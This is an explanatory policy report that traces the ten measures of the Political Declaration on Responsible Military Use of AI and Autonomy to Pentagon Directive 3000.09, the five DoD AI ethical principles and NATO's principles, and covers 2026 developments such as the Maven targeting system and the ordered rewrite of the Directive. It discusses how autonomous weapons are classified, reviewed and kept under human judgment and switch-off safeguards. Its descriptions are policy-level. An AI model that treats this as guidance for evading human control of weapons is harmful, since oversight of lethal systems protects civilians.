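# The ten measures of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and their sources in Pentagon policy

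## What the declaration is and what its ten measures say

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page statement of how governments think their armed forces should build, deploy and operate artificial intelligence (AI). US officials developed it with allies and partners, and other governments then endorsed it. Governments that publicly back the text are called endorsing states, and endorsement creates no legal obligation. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (American Journal of International Law, 2023) described the first version as an international edition of policy from NATO and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, or DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025). The main Pentagon sources are Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and five ethical principles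 for AI from 2020.

The State Department released that first version on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. It contained twelve statements of good practice, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced. The final text followed in November 2023 with ten measures, lettered A to J. The drafters had dropped a statement on human control over nuclear weapons, moved one on further talks between states into a separate list of pledges, and kept the other ten, rewording most of them.

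### Four parts, ten measures

The Declaration consists of an opening paragraph, the ten measures, six pledges and a closing paragraph of definitions. The pledges cover follow-up, such as carrying out the measures and making the endorsement public.

The opening paragraph sets out the aims. Military use of AI should be ethical and responsible and should strengthen international security. Forces should remain accountable for it, within a human chain of command. States should weigh risks against benefits and minimize accidents and unintended bias. The paragraph also restates that military AI must comply with international law, above all international humanitarian law, which limits the effects of armed conflict. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this law protects people who are not fighting, or have stopped, and restricts the means and methods of warfare. It applies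 whichever side started the war. US officials usually call it the law of war.

States should apply the measures "at relevant stages" of a system's life. The declaration names three stages (development, deployment and use) but does not define them. In ordinary usage, development covers design, data gathering, training and testing. Deployment is the handover of a working system to the forces that need it, and use is what those forces do with it. A program that scans drone video is in development while engineers train it on labelled images, is deployed when a headquarters installs it, and is in use when an analyst opens it during an operation.

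In plain words, the ten measures are these:

- A: States should make sure that their military organizations adopt these principles and put them into practice.
- B: States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within international law, and should consider how AI could help them apply humanitarian law and protect civilians.
- C: Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons included.
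- D: States should act to minimize unintended bias in military AI.
- E: The personnel concerned should take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use AI.
- F: Developers should work with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that the state's own defense personnel can understand and audit.
- G: People who use AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to know its limits, to judge each use in context and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without exercising one's own judgment.
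- H: Every military AI capability should have an explicit, well-defined use, and engineers should build it for that use.
- I: States should test military AI rigorously for safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life, and should check that systems which go on learning have not lost critical safety features.
- J: States should put safeguards in place against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

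Some official accounts number the measures instead of lettering them. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article for the Pentagon's news service, lists them in the same order from 1 to 10.

On 13 November 2023, two Pentagon officials published a commentary that explains the measures one by one, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). It is the fullest guide to what the drafters had in mind. Shawn Steene, a senior adviser on autonomous weapons policy in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army's Judge Advocate General on the law of war, had no part in developing it. They say they wrote the commentary to promote the Declaration and to prompt discussion of it. Their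 reading is therefore good evidence of American intent, but much weaker evidence of what any other endorsing state thinks it has accepted, since the Declaration does not refer to an agreed commentary.

Steene and Jenks's notes help show which stages of a system's life each measure covers. Measure C covers development and deployment but not use. Steene and Jenks think this is deliberate, and they point to measures B, E and G for the conduct of people who operate a system. Measure F covers only development, while measure I covers the whole life cycle. Some measures also depend on others. For example, the testing in measure I depends on the uses defined in measure H, because engineers can test a system properly only after someone has decided what it is for. Steene and Jenks therefore advise reading the ten measures together.

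### What "not legally binding" means

The Declaration does not add to or change any state's obligations under international law. If an endorsing state fields untested targeting software, it breaks its commitment under measure I. Other governments may say so, but the Declaration gives them no legal claim. If that state's forces then rely on the software to attack civilians unlawfully, they violate humanitarian law, as they would have without the Declaration.

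This is why the opening paragraph can use the word "must" even though the declaration is not binding. The duty to obey the law comes from outside the declaration. Steene and Jenks explain the phrase "applicable international law" in the same way: states have joined different treaties, so their duties differ, but the fundamental principles of humanitarian law are customary law and bind every state.

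Governments use non-binding instruments because they are quick and flexible. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and develops international law, the United States described them as a routine way to record shared understandings and make political commitments with few procedural requirements. An American president can enter into one without approval from Congress.

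Drafters use vocabulary to signal that a document is non-binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid the titles "treaty" and "agreement", the noun "Parties" and the verbs "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to prefer words such as "should". The Declaration's wording fits this advice closely. It is a "political declaration", its supporters are "endorsing States", and all ten measures use "should".

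The pledges are less clearly non-binding, because they begin with "will". The guidance recommends against that word because, in American practice, it does not by itself show that a commitment is non-binding. Elsewhere it tends to signal that a commitment is non-binding, and the US submission quotes a standard handbook on treaty law in which "will" is a typical choice for states that do not want a treaty. The guidance also says that an express disclaimer of legal force can be useful, but the Declaration has none. Its status has to be inferred from its title, its verbs and the American statements that accompanied it. Those statements leave little doubt, since US officials presented the text from the start as a set of non-binding guidelines.

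### The definitions of AI and autonomy

The declaration's closing paragraph gives a working definition of AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". Its examples of such tasks are recognizing patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and generating recommendations. An AI application may steer a physical machine or perform purely digital tasks.

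This sentence comes almost entirely from the Department of Defense's public summary of its 2018 AI strategy, where the last example was "taking action". The February 2023 version of the declaration, quoted in DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, kept that example. The final text replaces it with "generating recommendations", wording that Steene and Jenks reproduce without comment. The change makes clear that software which only gives advice counts as AI. Machines that act are still covered, because the next sentence of the definition includes software that guides an autonomous vehicle or weapon.

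The definition is loose in other ways. It does not mention machine learning or any other technique, so a program that follows handwritten rules could qualify if its task would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition is also optional, since AI "may be understood" this way and the endorsing states acknowledge that the concept is open to a range of interpretations. Two of these states could classify the same logistics software differently without either contradicting the text.

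Under the same paragraph, autonomy may be understood as a spectrum and as involving "a system operating without further human intervention after activation". The February 2023 version had only the second description. The two are hard to reconcile, since operating without further intervention sounds like the far end of a spectrum. However, no measure depends on where a system falls on it. All ten apply to military AI capabilities, "including those enabling autonomous functions and systems". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that a weapon can select and attack targets by itself without AI, and that some analysts count landmines in this class. Although the Declaration's title includes the word "autonomy", on a plain reading it does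 not cover a mine with a simple pressure fuse.

### From payroll to target lists

The declaration does not define "military AI capabilities", although the phrase or a close variant appears in every measure. Steene and Jenks insist that it covers more than AI-enabled or autonomous weapons. They also include finance, payroll and accounting systems, software for recruiting, retaining and promoting personnel, tools that collect and combine intelligence, and decision aids for leaders at every level. Vergun gave the same list, almost word for word, nine days later, which makes it the department's settled position rather than the opinion of two officials, though it is still the position of only one endorsing state.

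The same ten measures must cover both a program that calculates salaries and one that guides a missile, which helps to explain why words like "appropriate" and "relevant" occur so often in them. Steene and Jenks say that testing and safeguards should be more rigorous when the consequences of a failure would be worse, but the Declaration itself contains no such sliding scale.

Software that recommends targets to a human is the standard example of a military AI capability that is not itself a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish such decision support systems from autonomous weapons by what happens after the machine has identified a target. An autonomous weapon can apply force with no further human input, whereas a decision support system gives its result to a person, so a false identification does harm only if somebody acts on it. Autonomous weapons operate during an attack, but support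 software can also contribute earlier, when planners set goals and draw up target lists, and later, when they assess the damage.

The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, an American command-and-control platform built largely on software from Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it is used. Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

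Maven also shows that the boundary between office and war software now means little in practice. The Pentagon has extended the system to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

American commanders stress the human role in targeting. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The value of that role depends on the person filling it. CSIS reports that in army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A small staff handling that volume has less time for each recommendation, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can reduce the human to a passive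 approver. A system that only advises then becomes harder to distinguish from a weapon.

Hvylya's *Absolutely a weapons system*, a report on Katrina Manson's book about Maven, quotes Emelia Probasco, a former Navy fire control officer, who considers Maven a weapons system and wants its users trained accordingly. Other targeting experts in the book disagree. The label matters little under the Declaration, because the ten measures cover both weapons and advisory software, but it matters far more under Directive 3000.09, which governs weapon systems.

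## Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is a standing instruction from the Pentagon's leaders to the rest of the department. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. It stayed in force, with an administrative update in 2017, until 25 January 2023, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced it with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Directive binds every organization in the department, from the armed services to the inspector general, but not the CIA or allied armies. It covers every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use in combat.

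The department can rewrite the Directive on its own, whereas no single government can rewrite the Declaration for the others. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, Breaking Defense reported. Congress could write the Directive's rules into statute, but by April 2026 it had only asked for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a 2023 law that requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

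The main purpose of both versions of the Directive is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which the 2023 text defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The causes of failure considered in the Directive include coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, lost communications, human error and unforeseen situations.

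This makes the Directive mainly a rule about reliability. If a weapon kills exactly the people its commander meant to kill, no unintended engagement has occurred, even if the attack was a crime. The law of war covers such attacks, and the Directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to obey that law. A sentence added in 2023 explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which is less strict than requiring the lowest possible risk. It gives no figure for what is acceptable.

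### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator. Selecting a target means identifying it for attack. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

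A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may automatically find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself through the final approach.

If a soldier picks out a tank and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though the soldier can't control the missile after launch. The definition specifically includes such "fire and forget" munitions, even those that lock on to the target only after launch. Their crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. If a second tank drives into view at the wrong moment, the missile may hit that one instead. That would be an unintended engagement,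 but the missile would still count as semi-autonomous.

Now suppose the soldier launches a munition that circles over a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model. The soldier has chosen an area and a type of target but no particular tank. Under the 2023 text, a type of target "does not constitute a specific target group", so this munition is autonomous. If the soldier instead spots a column of ten tanks and sends an identical munition against that column, the munition is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it selects which of the ten to hit, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group.

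The definition of a group has no maximum size and does not cover what happens if the column scatters or mixes with other vehicles before the munition arrives. A separate rule helps by requiring designers to make sure that a weapon finishes its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise breaks off or requests more input.

The directive's two main definitions overlap, because a weapon is classed as autonomous by what it *can* do and as semi-autonomous by what its users *intend* it to do. A drone with software for hunting on its own, whose crews have orders to select every target themselves, meets both definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones through doctrine and policy alone. A weapon intended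 only for semi-autonomous use skips the senior review, in which top officials approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use it autonomously without first getting that approval. But only orders to its users keep such a weapon semi-autonomous, and these are easier to change than hardware.

### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

The Directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports of a ban, stating that US policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using such weapons. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other outlets on the day of the 2023 reissue that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Most autonomous weapons need the senior review, including any designed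 to target people. A few, such as supervised defenses against incoming missiles, need only the approvals that any weapon needs.

In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons because it considered today's most advanced AI too unreliable for them. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was insisting on a limit that the government's own policy did not contain. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

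The Directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Contrary to another common belief, the Directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target or target group. Only semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop. With a supervised weapon the human is "on the loop", watching and able to intervene, and with other autonomous weapons the human is "out of the loop". None of these phrases appears in either version of the Directive.

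The Pentagon's own staff have added to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Defense Department official cites the Directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may fairly describe current practice, but it does not describe the text, which defines a class of weapons by their ability to attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved.

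### What the Directive leaves out

The 2023 version does not apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The final exclusion, added in 2023, is the widest. It is also where the Directive differs most from the Declaration, whose ten measures apply to all military AI. The Declaration covers payroll software, an AI tool for breaking into computer networks, an image-recognition program on an unarmed drone and a mine with an AI sensor that tells trucks from tanks, while the Directive covers none of them.

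A weapon can also fall under the Directive but not the Declaration, because the Directive covers autonomy whether or not it involves AI. A defensive gun that follows simple fixed rules must satisfy the Directive, but the Declaration applies to it only if a state counts those rules as AI.

Software that recommends targets, such as the Maven system, is the most contested case. The Directive refers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". If Maven is not a weapon system, none of the Directive's rules on testing, training or interfaces apply to it. If it is one, it looks semi-autonomous, since it points out possible targets and leaves the selection to its user. The rules would then apply, but Maven would not need the senior review.

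The directive's limit to weapon systems matters because targeting can go wrong long before anyone fires a weapon. NOTUS reports that the military's use of AI to identify likely targets came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran. The school was reportedly listed as a military facility in outdated data. The directive does little about outdated targeting data, but the Declaration's measures on data, training and testing are relevant to such a mistake, to the extent that AI played a part in it.

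The difference in scope also affects how to read the measures that borrow from the Directive. Under Measure E, for example, personnel should take "appropriate care" with military AI, and this includes accountants and recruiters. In the Directive, the phrase describes how people should handle weapons that can kill.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 reissue "not a major policy change" and attributed its timing to the ten-year rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the new text revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

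The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No mention | AI in weapons must be consistent with the five AI ethical principles and the Responsible AI Pathway, the plan for applying them |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks; a type of target does not count |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
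| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | For crewed platforms and bases; may not select humans as targets | For uncrewed vehicles and vessels too; may select only materiel (equipment) as targets |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting their own targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |
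| Help with the senior review | None | A working group and a flow chart |

The first row matters most for the Declaration. The 2023 Directive reproduces the five principles in full, so a single document now contains both of the main American sources of the ten measures. The Directive came out 22 days before the February 2023 version of the Declaration. It also made the principles part of a binding rule, at least for weapons. The rule's effect still depends on compliance, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that, according to officials, Pentagon AI projects do not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines.

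The new definition of a target group closed a loophole. Under the 2012 directive, the developer of a munition that searched for one model of tank could have argued that all such tanks in an area were a "specific target group". The munition would then have counted as semi-autonomous and been exempt from senior review.

Some of the deletions change less than they appear to. The drafters changed "human operator" to "operator" throughout, but they also defined an operator as a person. They deleted the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets when their radio link failed, but under the 2023 text a drone designed to choose targets in that situation has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs the senior review anyway. An urgent waiver can now cover the legal review that forms part of the senior review, but another paragraph of the Directive requires the armed services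 to carry out legal reviews of these weapons, and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph.

The working group was a response to complaints like that of one critic of the old process, quoted by Breaking Defense, who said it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do, who do I talk to". Representatives of the department's policy, engineering, testing and legal offices now sit on the group. They advise whether a weapon needs the senior review and help its developers spot problems in advance.

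### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Directive and called for annual reviews. The memorandum cites the rapid progress of AI and the need to adopt systems that respect the chain of command.

The memorandum requires only that the new text be consistent with its general policy, without specifying any sentence to add or remove. One passage of that policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while another requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Pentagon could cite the first to shorten the senior review or the second to add tests. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use but does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central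 requirement of both existing versions of the directive.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months, which is a reason to review policies often. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, said its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was not very worried about a revision, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

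Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, was more concerned. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that a host country might restrict American bases or overflights after such an incident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a poorly tested weapon.

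Gallego asked six questions. They concern:

- how the new Directive will prevent friendly fire
- whether the Pentagon has assessed the risk that adversaries will exploit incidents to undermine American access to allied territory
- how it balances speed against the danger of manipulation
- what protects civilians in host countries
- whether and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory
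- which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm

Senator Gallego's question about friendly fire covers "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" as well as weapons. The 2023 Directive does not cover such software unless it is part of a weapon system, so a full answer would need either a broader Directive or a different policy. Gallego asked for replies by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* made the letter public. A week after he sent it, NOTUS reported that he had received no reply.

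Tan described the update as still pending in late July 2026. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no new version had come to light by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret. Congress may add its own instructions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee approved a defense bill on 5 June, the same day as the memorandum, that would also direct the Pentagon to update the Directive. None of this would change the Declaration's measures, which would keep the wording borrowed from Pentagon policy even if the Pentagon dropped it.

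## The five AI ethical principles and how their wording passed into the declaration

The Declaration takes more of its wording from the five AI ethical principles than from any other text, and the principles help explain its breadth. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, whereas the principles apply to "AI capabilities" of every kind. The Declaration adapts that phrase to "military AI capabilities."

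### From an advisory board to Pentagon policy

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives, scientists and academics that advises the secretary of defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it at the time. Pentagon leaders asked the board for advice on AI ethics in 2018, the same year that thousands of Google employees protested their company's work on Project Maven, the image-recognition effort that grew into the Maven Smart System. The board consulted experts and the public for about 15 months and voted on 31 October 2019 to recommend five principles. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, keeping the headings but editing the text.

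Several of Esper's edits appear in the Declaration. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, but Esper chose "minimize", which is also the verb in measure D. He added "care" to the board's call for appropriate human judgment, and "care" is now the key word of measure E. He also widened the group expected to understand how a system works from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", a phrase that measure F uses in slightly altered form.

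Esper also removed the board's statement that people should remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, and its mention of "escalatory" behavior as a reason to shut a system down. Neither point appears in the Declaration's measures. He replaced the board's "should" with "will", which turned advice into a commitment, but the Declaration went back to "should".

### What the five principles require

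The Department of Defense reproduced the principles in the 2023 Directive:

- Responsible: personnel will "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and will remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department will "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
- Traceable: relevant personnel will have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". This includes "transparent and auditable" methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
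- Reliable: AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses". The department will test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses across their entire life cycles".
- Governable: the department will engineer AI to fulfill its intended functions, with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

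The five principles can be illustrated with a program that searches drone video for military trucks. Under the first, the analyst who passes on the program's findings is responsible for them. Under the second, developers check whether the program mistakes one region's farm vehicles for army trucks. The third requires records of the images used to train the program, in a form that the people concerned can understand. Under the fourth, someone writes down the program's intended use, such as searching daylight video of roads, and engineers test it for that use. The fifth requires a way to switch the program off if it starts to flag ambulances.

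The principles set no thresholds, such as how much judgment is appropriate or how much testing is enough, so a program manager could claim to satisfy all five without measuring anything.

### The plan for applying them

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, tried to make the principles more practical. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that she had reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and set out six areas of work, which the department calls tenets. The tenets cover governance, users' trust in AI, the product and acquisition life cycle, validation of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce.

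In 2022, the Responsible AI Pathway divided the six areas into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular organizations. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, provides guidance and policy. The armed services and defense agencies do most of the work and find the staff for it. Officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the services and agencies completed was to appoint or hire people to lead on responsible AI.

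Speed was already one of the Pathway's aims, although later American policy gave it more weight. By GAO's summary, the Pathway argues that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so responsible development leads to faster adoption. Steene and Jenks quote its explanation of appropriate care, under which developers consider risks from the start of a project and try to reduce them "while enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs".

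The 2023 Directive then made compliance with both documents part of weapons approval. Before a weapon with AI enters formal development, officials conducting the senior review must verify that its developers have plans to comply with the principles and the Pathway. Before the weapon is fielded, they must verify that its deployment and use will comply. Commanders in the field have the same duty when they use such weapons.

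The Directive also instructs the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. This implies that nobody could test a weapon against the principles as they stood. The Declaration has no such instruction. Its measures keep much of the principles' general language, and each endorsing state has to work out its own tests.

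### The source of each measure

The table compares the final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* with the two Pentagon sources. A measure is marked "copied" if nearly all of its key words appear in Pentagon text, "adapted" if some do, and "new" if its wording has no close match there. The numbers refer to paragraphs of the 2023 Directive.

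| Measure | Pentagon source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A: adopting the principles | None | New |
| B: law and civilians | Directive 2.9.c, legal reviews | Adapted; sentence on civilians new |
| C: senior oversight | Directive 1.2.c, senior review | New wording for an existing practice |
| D: unintended bias | Equitable | Copied, except "proactive" |
| E: appropriate care | Responsible; Directive 1.2.b | Adapted |
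| F: transparency and audit | Traceable; Directive 1.2.a(2)(c) | Copied |
| G: training | Traceable; Directive 2.9.b(7)–(8) | Adapted; automation bias new |
| H: defined uses | Reliable; governable | Copied |
| I: testing and assurance | Reliable; Directive section 3 | Mostly copied |
| J: safeguards | Governable | Adapted |

Steene and Jenks confirm two of these rows. They state that measure D is based on the equitable principle, and they give the Directive's senior reviews as an example of what measure C calls for. The other rows rest on a comparison of the texts. In some, such as measure H with its "explicit, well-defined uses", the match is close enough to leave little doubt. The source of measure B is less certain, because legal review of weapons is a widespread practice rooted in treaty law, and the drafters could have thought of it without the Directive.

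The five principles became ten measures partly because the drafters divided some of the principles. They put the half of the reliable principle on defined uses into measure H and the half on testing into measure I. They also split the governable principle. Its requirement that engineers build a system for its intended functions went into measure H, and the rest became measure J.

Measures B and C come from the Directive, which also supplied phrases to E, F, G and I. Measure F shares the traceable principle's list of methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. But its requirement that these be "transparent to and auditable by" relevant defense personnel closely follows a clause of the Directive about the hardware and software of weapons. The drafters extended this design rule for weapons to all military AI, including payroll programs.

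Measure A is the only one without a source in American policy, because the Pentagon had already adopted its principles in 2020 and, in 2022, planned how to apply them. The measure asks other governments to take the same two steps. Steene and Jenks explain that endorsement is meant to involve work inside military organizations as well as political support.

### How much came from NATO

In October 2021, NATO's defense ministers adopted six principles of responsible use as part of the alliance's first AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five of them correspond to the Pentagon's and share much of their language. For example, NATO's text also has "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases". The sixth, lawfulness, commits members to develop and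 use AI in line with national and international law. The Pentagon's five have no equivalent, because Esper presented them as an addition to existing legal duties. The Declaration is closer to NATO here, since measure B deals with the law separately.

The clearest sign of NATO's influence is one word in measure D. The February 2023 version of the Declaration had the Pentagon's wording, "deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias. The final text has "proactive steps", the phrase in NATO's principle on bias. Steene and Jenks quote that principle and call it very similar to the measure.

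Measure J changed in the same direction. The February 2023 version repeated the governable principle almost exactly, calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". In the final text, disengaging or deactivating systems is one example of how states should be able to respond "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO's principle on governability likewise calls for an ability to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", and ends with the same "when such systems" clause.

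Both changes were made in the months between the two versions, but without a published drafting history, it is impossible to tell who proposed them. An ally could have asked for them, or American officials could have chosen language that allies had already accepted.

The Declaration borrows from NATO's principles, but most of the language they share began in the Pentagon. The alliance adopted its principles 20 months after Esper's memorandum and took much of their vocabulary from it. NATO's principles also have no counterpart to the senior oversight in measure C, the training against automation bias in measure G, or the check in measure I that a learning system has kept its critical safety features. Measures C and G and that part of measure I draw largely on the Directive.

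The origin of a phrase matters less to an endorsing state than whether it had already accepted the idea. By 2023, NATO governments had committed themselves to most of the content of measures B, D, E, F, H, I and J, so endorsing the Declaration added little to their commitments. Steene and Jenks credit "allies and partners" with a share in the Declaration, but the only identifiable allied contributions to the measures are the NATO phrasing in D and J and possibly the sentence on protecting civilians in B. That sentence was absent from the February 2023 version and has no match in the five principles.

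### Whether the principles are still in force

The five principles and the Pathway appear to remain in force, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the term "responsible AI" a different meaning in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). This six-page memorandum was one of three coordinated memoranda of 9 January 2026 that set an "AI-first" agenda, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for defense contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

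One passage of the memorandum is presented as a clarification of responsible AI, and its heading contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". It bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. It also requires models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses, and orders that contracts include terms to that effect. The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for buying AI.

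Hegseth went further in a speech on 12 January. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own report of the speech, quotes him as saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He announced that responsible AI would from then on mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely" and within the law. Security is part of the "reliable" principle, but this definition leaves out human judgment, auditable development, defined uses and the ability to switch a system off.

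"Equitable" is also the name of the principle behind measure D. Hegseth was attacking diversity programs and "social justice", whereas the principle covers unintended bias of any kind, including bias that makes a program mistake a farm vehicle for an army truck. A demand for truthful AI would, if anything, support work on such errors. But by dismissing "equitable AI" in his speech, Hegseth gave officials little encouragement to pursue a principle of that name.

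Neither the speech nor the memorandum cancelled the principles. The memorandum does not mention them or the Pathway, but it instructs the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its orders. The Arms Control Association took Hegseth's new contract policy to imply that the department would reassess earlier restraints. However, the Pentagon had published no replacement for the 2023 Directive by early December 2026, so the principles were still binding for AI in weapons. In October 2026, GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles, and the Pathway as the document that assigns the work. It treated the January memorandum as the latest step in the same policy.

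President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 did not clearly repeal the principles or the Pathway either. It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and "associated guidance". Both the principles and the Pathway predate Biden's memorandum, so the natural reading is that they survive. But the Pentagon must also make its other policies consistent with Trump's memorandum once new guidance is out. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), highlights an annual review of key guidance, which would give officials regular opportunities to change the principles and the Pathway.

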